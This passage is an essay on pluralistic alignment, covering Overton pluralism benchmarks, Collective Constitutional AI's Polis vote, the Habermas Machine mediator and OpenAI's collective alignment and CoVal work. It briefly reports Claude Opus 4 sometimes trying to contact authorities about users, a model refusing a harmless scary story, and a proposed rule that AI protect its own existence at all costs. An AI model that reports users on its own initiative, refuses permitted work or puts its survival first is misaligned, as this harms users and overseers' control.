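A user who sees one draw from a lottery cannot tell that other answers were possible. A model can instead set out the main reasonable views in one answer. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. If asked whether torture can ever be justified, such a model would explain the case for an absolute ban and the case for allowing it in emergencies, without choosing between them.

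Ordinary training may already push models partly in this direction. Answers become less varied after alignment training. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that much of this apparent loss came from filtering out poor answers and combining material from several answers into a single longer one.

Direct measurements are less encouraging. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2026), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues surveyed 1,209 people, chosen to represent the US population, about eight models' answers to 60 questions. On average, the models' answers represented between 35% and 41% of the distinct viewpoints on a question. Newer models may do better.

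Developers can train a model to cover several views in its answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that consistently covered more views, and covered them more accurately, than either prompting a model for several perspectives or combining several models, as Modular Pluralism does.

The methods ranked in the same order when the researchers changed the model that judges whether an answer contains a given view, but their scores changed. On one measure, Modular Pluralism scored 31.4 with one judging model and 60.3 with another. Such scores can show which method is better, but not how close any method comes to covering every view.

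Each of these scores also depends on a list of views that somebody compiled. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the sources of these lists. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use people's explicit judgments, another project extracts claims from online discussions, and a third concentrates on disagreements in health care. A benchmark can't penalise a model for omitting a view that its compilers never collected. The survey therefore recommends that benchmarks record who judged each view reasonable, because that determines whose range of reasonable views they measure. A view that is ordinary in Texas may be fringe in Sweden, so a model trained on an American list will present American disagreements to Swedes.

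Deciding what counts as reasonable can itself be a value conflict. The parent who wanted a science curriculum without evolution would probably like creationism on the list, and most biologists would object that presenting it as one view among several misleads the child. Overton pluralism makes such disputes easier to see, though it doesn't avoid them. A reader can notice that the list omits her view, but if she gets only the top-scoring answer, she can't tell which others were considered.

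Showing several answers also suits questions better than tasks. A model can describe three views of torture in three paragraphs, but a landlord who asks for a letter to a tenant will send only one. The model can offer a threatening draft and a polite one, but the landlord then chooses between them without the tenant having any say.

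## Can people bargain over a model's rules before training?

The tenant could have had a say earlier if the developer had asked both landlords and tenants about such letters before training the model. People have bargained over an algorithm's rules before. In the early 2000s, critics complained that the American system for allocating donated kidneys treated older patients unfairly and neglected medical urgency. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) recount how patients, experts and advocates worked through many rounds of consultation. They arrived at a ten-variable formula that both doctors and patient groups praised, but the process took 20 years.

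AI developers replace their models far more often than that, so they have looked for quicker ways to consult the public. These methods let people say what they want, but nobody can use them to refuse a deal.

### What a refusal is worth

A legislator can vote no, so her yes vote is some evidence that she prefers the bill to what would happen if it failed. An annotator's click isn't evidence that she accepts the rule produced by combining everyone's clicks, because nobody asks her about that rule.

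A public panel has little power when it rejects a company's rules, because the company can still train on them. The company could give the panel real power by promising that a contested rule will not take effect without the panel's approval. It would then have to offer something to get that approval. None of the projects described below made such a promise.

### Why the losers might accept the result

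People who dislike a principle may still accept it if the process that chose it gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair instead of trying to identify the true moral theory.

*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) describes a decision as a triple (x, f, y), where x is the input, such as everyone's preferences, f is the rule that combines it, and y is the outcome. Some people care only about y and others only about f. Many care about both, like the researcher in the paper's example who wants a conference to choose its best paper by plurality vote, unless her own paper wins, in which case any rule will do. A company that publishes its finished specification discloses y, but that doesn't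 address objections to f. The company also decides whom to ask and what to ask them, so it can bias the result even if every vote counts equally.

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson put more weight on sacrifice. In *The Spirit of Compromise* (2012), they describe a compromise as a deal that improves on the status quo and in which each side gives something up, with the other side partly determining what that is. The losers can then see that their opponents gave something up too. In the video game example, standard preference training doesn't produce this kind of compromise, because the 45 cautious annotators got their first choice, the answer with a warning, and conceded nothing. A company has its own commercial and legal interests, so on this view it also has to give up something it wanted, rather than only settle disputes between groups of users.

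In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), Avishai Margalit argues that people should never make a compromise that establishes or maintains a regime of cruelty and humiliation, even for the sake of peace. He calls such compromises rotten, and his examples include the US Constitution's accommodation of slavery. The delegates bargained and made concessions, but enslaved people suffered the consequences. For a company, this implies that no public vote could justify training a model to help a government persecute a minority. The category is narrow, though. A dispute about warnings on violent game plots falls far outside it, and a company that treated every unwelcome proposal as rotten would be avoiding the argument.

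### A constitution by public vote

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, ran the best-known public exercise in 2023. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, representative of the population by age, gender, income and geography, but screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

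The participants never discussed anything with each other. The researchers sorted them by voting pattern into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' estimated levels of support:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

They accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72. Suppose group A is twice the size of group B, and everyone in A and 70% of B support a statement. It scores 0.70 and fails, although 90% of all participants support it. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and passes. Either group could therefore block a statement if more than about 28% of its members did not agree with it.

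*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls this a kind of majority rule, but a bare majority was nowhere near enough. The formula protects only the groups that the sorting finds, though, so a religious minority of 5% spread across both groups could not have blocked anything. The cut-off depended on the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, not on how much agreement a rule ought to have. If the constitution had contained 150 ideas, more divisive statements would have got in.

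### Where the disputes went

The participants' more contentious proposals met different fates.

| Proposal | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| AI should accept people of all races, religions, sexual orientations and so on | Adopted |
| Developers should not train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) | Dropped because too few people agreed |
| AI should put the common good before individual rights | Dropped because the two groups did not both support it |
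| AI should put individual liberty before collective welfare | Dropped for the same reason |
| AI should report illegal activity | Removed by the moderators as irrelevant |

He and colleagues present the proposals on acceptance and DEI as an overt conflict. The proposals aren't quite opposites, since a person can welcome everybody and still dislike diversity programmes. The vote did produce a clear result on this subject, and the opponents of DEI lost.

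The vote produced no agreement on liberty and the common good, and both proposals were dropped. According to He and colleagues, law has a similar convention: if a legislature adopts two truly contradictory provisions together, neither takes effect. A judge can then turn to the rest of the law. A model will still get questions that set liberty against the common good, such as whether a government should make vaccination compulsory, and it will answer them from whatever else it has learned. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

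The moderators removed a 2023 proposal about reporting crimes because the model had no means of reporting anything. That reason no longer held by 2025, when tests showed Claude Opus 4 sometimes trying to contact the authorities about users. Because the proposal had been removed, the public's view of it never counted.

The scoring formula also rewards vague wording, much as a vote in Congress does. One of the final constitution's 75 principles favours the response with "the most good qualities". He and colleagues single out "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable" as too vague to follow. Huang and colleagues report low polarisation and suggest that public input could transcend partisan divides. For the median statement, the polarisation they report is equivalent to a split of about 87% to 13% if nobody passes. Some of this agreement is surely real, for example on honesty. But support for "good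 qualities" is weak evidence that people want the same behaviour, and the researchers themselves warn that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

### What the public's model did differently

Huang and colleagues tested whether the vote mattered by training two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The two did equally well on language and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Disability was among the categories that improved more, which fits the public constitution's principle on accessibility.

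The two models' answers also differed in tone. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other responded that it had no view. Asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, the public's model answered yes and the other declined to advise. The researchers chose prompts they expected to bring out such differences, and they had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

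A vague principle can go wrong. For example, when asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while the other model wrote one. The researchers connect the refusal to a principle favouring the "least scary" response. The people who voted for that idea may well have been picturing a menacing machine rather than a ghost story, but they weren't asked on Polis what they meant.

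The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it was using. The rest of the public's list remained experimental.

### A mediator that searches for agreement

Unlike Polis, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine lets participants criticise the proposed agreement and see a new draft. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the UK on policy questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

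In a typical session, about five people each write a short opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. A ranked voting rule then combines the predicted rankings. The researchers chose a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Misspelt copies cause a related problem in standard preference training. The participants then rank the best drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system produces revised drafts, and the participants vote again. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

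In a direct comparison involving 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's by 56% to 44%. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. The criticisms helped, since participants preferred the revised statement to the first about two times in three and also ranked it above revisions from a version of the machine that wasn't given their criticisms.

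Tessler and colleagues also found that groups were less divided after mediation, whereas people who exchanged opinions without a mediator did not converge. They measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group that agrees with a position and the share that disagrees, so a split of 80% to 20% counts as 60 points.

The effect on minorities was mixed. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave minority views more than their share. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that support tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones. This may have been honest persuasion, and the researchers found that bias in the AI did not explain the shifts in opinion. People may also stop pressing an objection once they see it acknowledged.

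There is stronger evidence of real agreement from the Habermas Machine than from the Polis vote, because people read a proposal, objected to it and changed their minds. Independent raters also judged its statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, which suggests that it didn't win support by being vague. However, endorsing a statement didn't commit participants to anything. People may compromise more readily on the voting age in a 15-minute exercise than if the statement were about to become law.

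*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus, so a system that searches for the most widely endorsed text may work against the free discussion he had in mind. The paper draws on several such critiques to argue that people also need to be able to trace how a system used their words and contest the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants about the subject. That would matter a lot for chatbot rules, since few people can guess how a principle like "least scary" will change a model until they see its answers.

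*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit, the time people have to spend reading and writing, by exploring AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. Such a representative could in principle hold out for concessions, which annotators can't do. But it would need to know which concessions its user would accept, and reward models are still poor at predicting individual preferences. Recruitment may also be a problem. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a study in which people were less willing to join deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A panel of volunteers could therefore underrepresent the people with the strongest objections.

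### What OpenAI adopted and declined

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries about answers instead of principles. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts and explained the ranking. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time.

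That average could mean that a fifth of people object to nearly everything, or that nearly everyone objects to a fifth of the rankings. In fact the disagreements clustered around a few subjects, namely political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers turned them into proposed amendments, some drafted by people and some by a model, and sent them to an internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the main results:

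- OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic.
- It declined to allow more tailored political content, despite substantial support among participants, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
- It put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product development.

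So the public got a clearer version of an existing rule, and the company kept its position on the two larger questions. Its reasons are respectable. Participants judged each answer by itself, and OpenAI notes that they could rank erotica without considering children's safety. In a negotiation, though, the company would have explained that concern and asked what else they would accept, such as erotica with strict age checks. It did not even show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. But OpenAI did publish what it had refused and why, rather than dropping these disputes silently or covering them with a vague phrase, so people who disagree know what to argue against.

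A follow-up project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), recorded the reasons behind people's rankings. Participants from the same survey rated possible criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full dataset keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including some that contradict each other. A shorter "core" version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt.

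In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full dataset includes requests for the model to state a clear moral objection and also to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The core version includes neither, but it does include instructions to warn about the legal risks and challenge the stereotype, among other things. People were divided over whether a model should volunteer a moral judgment, much as they might be over the torture rule, and the core version resolves this by leaving out most of what they disagreed about. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core often reflects the dominant views among participants.

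Even with the full version, a developer who looks only at averages can miss a conflict. A criterion that half the participants rate 8 and the other half rate −8 averages zero, the same as one that nobody cares about. On new answers, the researchers' scores predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time, but matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The combined ranking is easier to predict partly because it averages away the differences between people.

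Bargaining in the ordinary sense seems to happen inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI was pleasantly surprised that staff can often reach real consensus, especially when they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make disagreements concrete. Congress had the opposite experience with "strong inference", where a more precise text would have lost votes. Much of the difference is probably that OpenAI's staff work for the same company and have no constituents to answer to. If outsiders with opposing interests also had to approve the text, precise wording would be harder to agree on, but the agreement would be worth more to the people it affects.

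### A legislative history for a model

AI constitutions still lack a counterpart to committee reports and debates, but the public projects have produced some of the material for one. Huang and colleagues released the anonymised votes, which show how many people supported a statement but not how they interpreted it. The Habermas Machine dataset comes closer to a committee record because it contains people's opinions and their criticisms of each draft. CoVal records what people wanted in particular cases.

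A judge model could read such a record alongside the rule. If the people who proposed "least scary" had talked only about threatening machines, the judge would have a good reason to let a model write ghost stories. A developer could check whether the record makes judge models disagree less, as He and colleagues did with reading instructions. The developer should also ask some participants whether the verdicts match what they meant, because the judges might all agree on a misreading.

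Lawyers' experience with legislative records suggests caution. He and colleagues acknowledge that the proper use of these records remains controversial, and two appeals courts drew opposite conclusions from the record of the 1995 securities act. In *Exxon Mobil v. Allapattah* (2005), the US Supreme Court refused to follow a House committee report that contradicted the text of a statute. Justice Kennedy warned that committee members, staff and lobbyists can use such reports to get results they could not achieve through the statute's text. The federal judge Robert Katzmann argued in *Judging Statutes* (2014) that courts should take the reports seriously because legislators rely on them to understand bills.

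Kennedy's worry applies more strongly to a record anyone can write in. Participants in the Polis exercise submitted some joke proposals and some alarming ones, including a rule that the AI must protect its own existence at all costs. If people knew judge models would read their comments, some would write them to steer the verdicts. A judge model with thousands of comments to draw on could also find support for almost any reading.

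A useful record would therefore separate what everyone accepted from what only one side argued. It would also list the questions that people knowingly left open and name someone to decide them. For the manager who doesn't want to hire women, the record could note that participants disagreed about whether the model should object on moral grounds. The judge model would then send that case to the named person instead of choosing a side.
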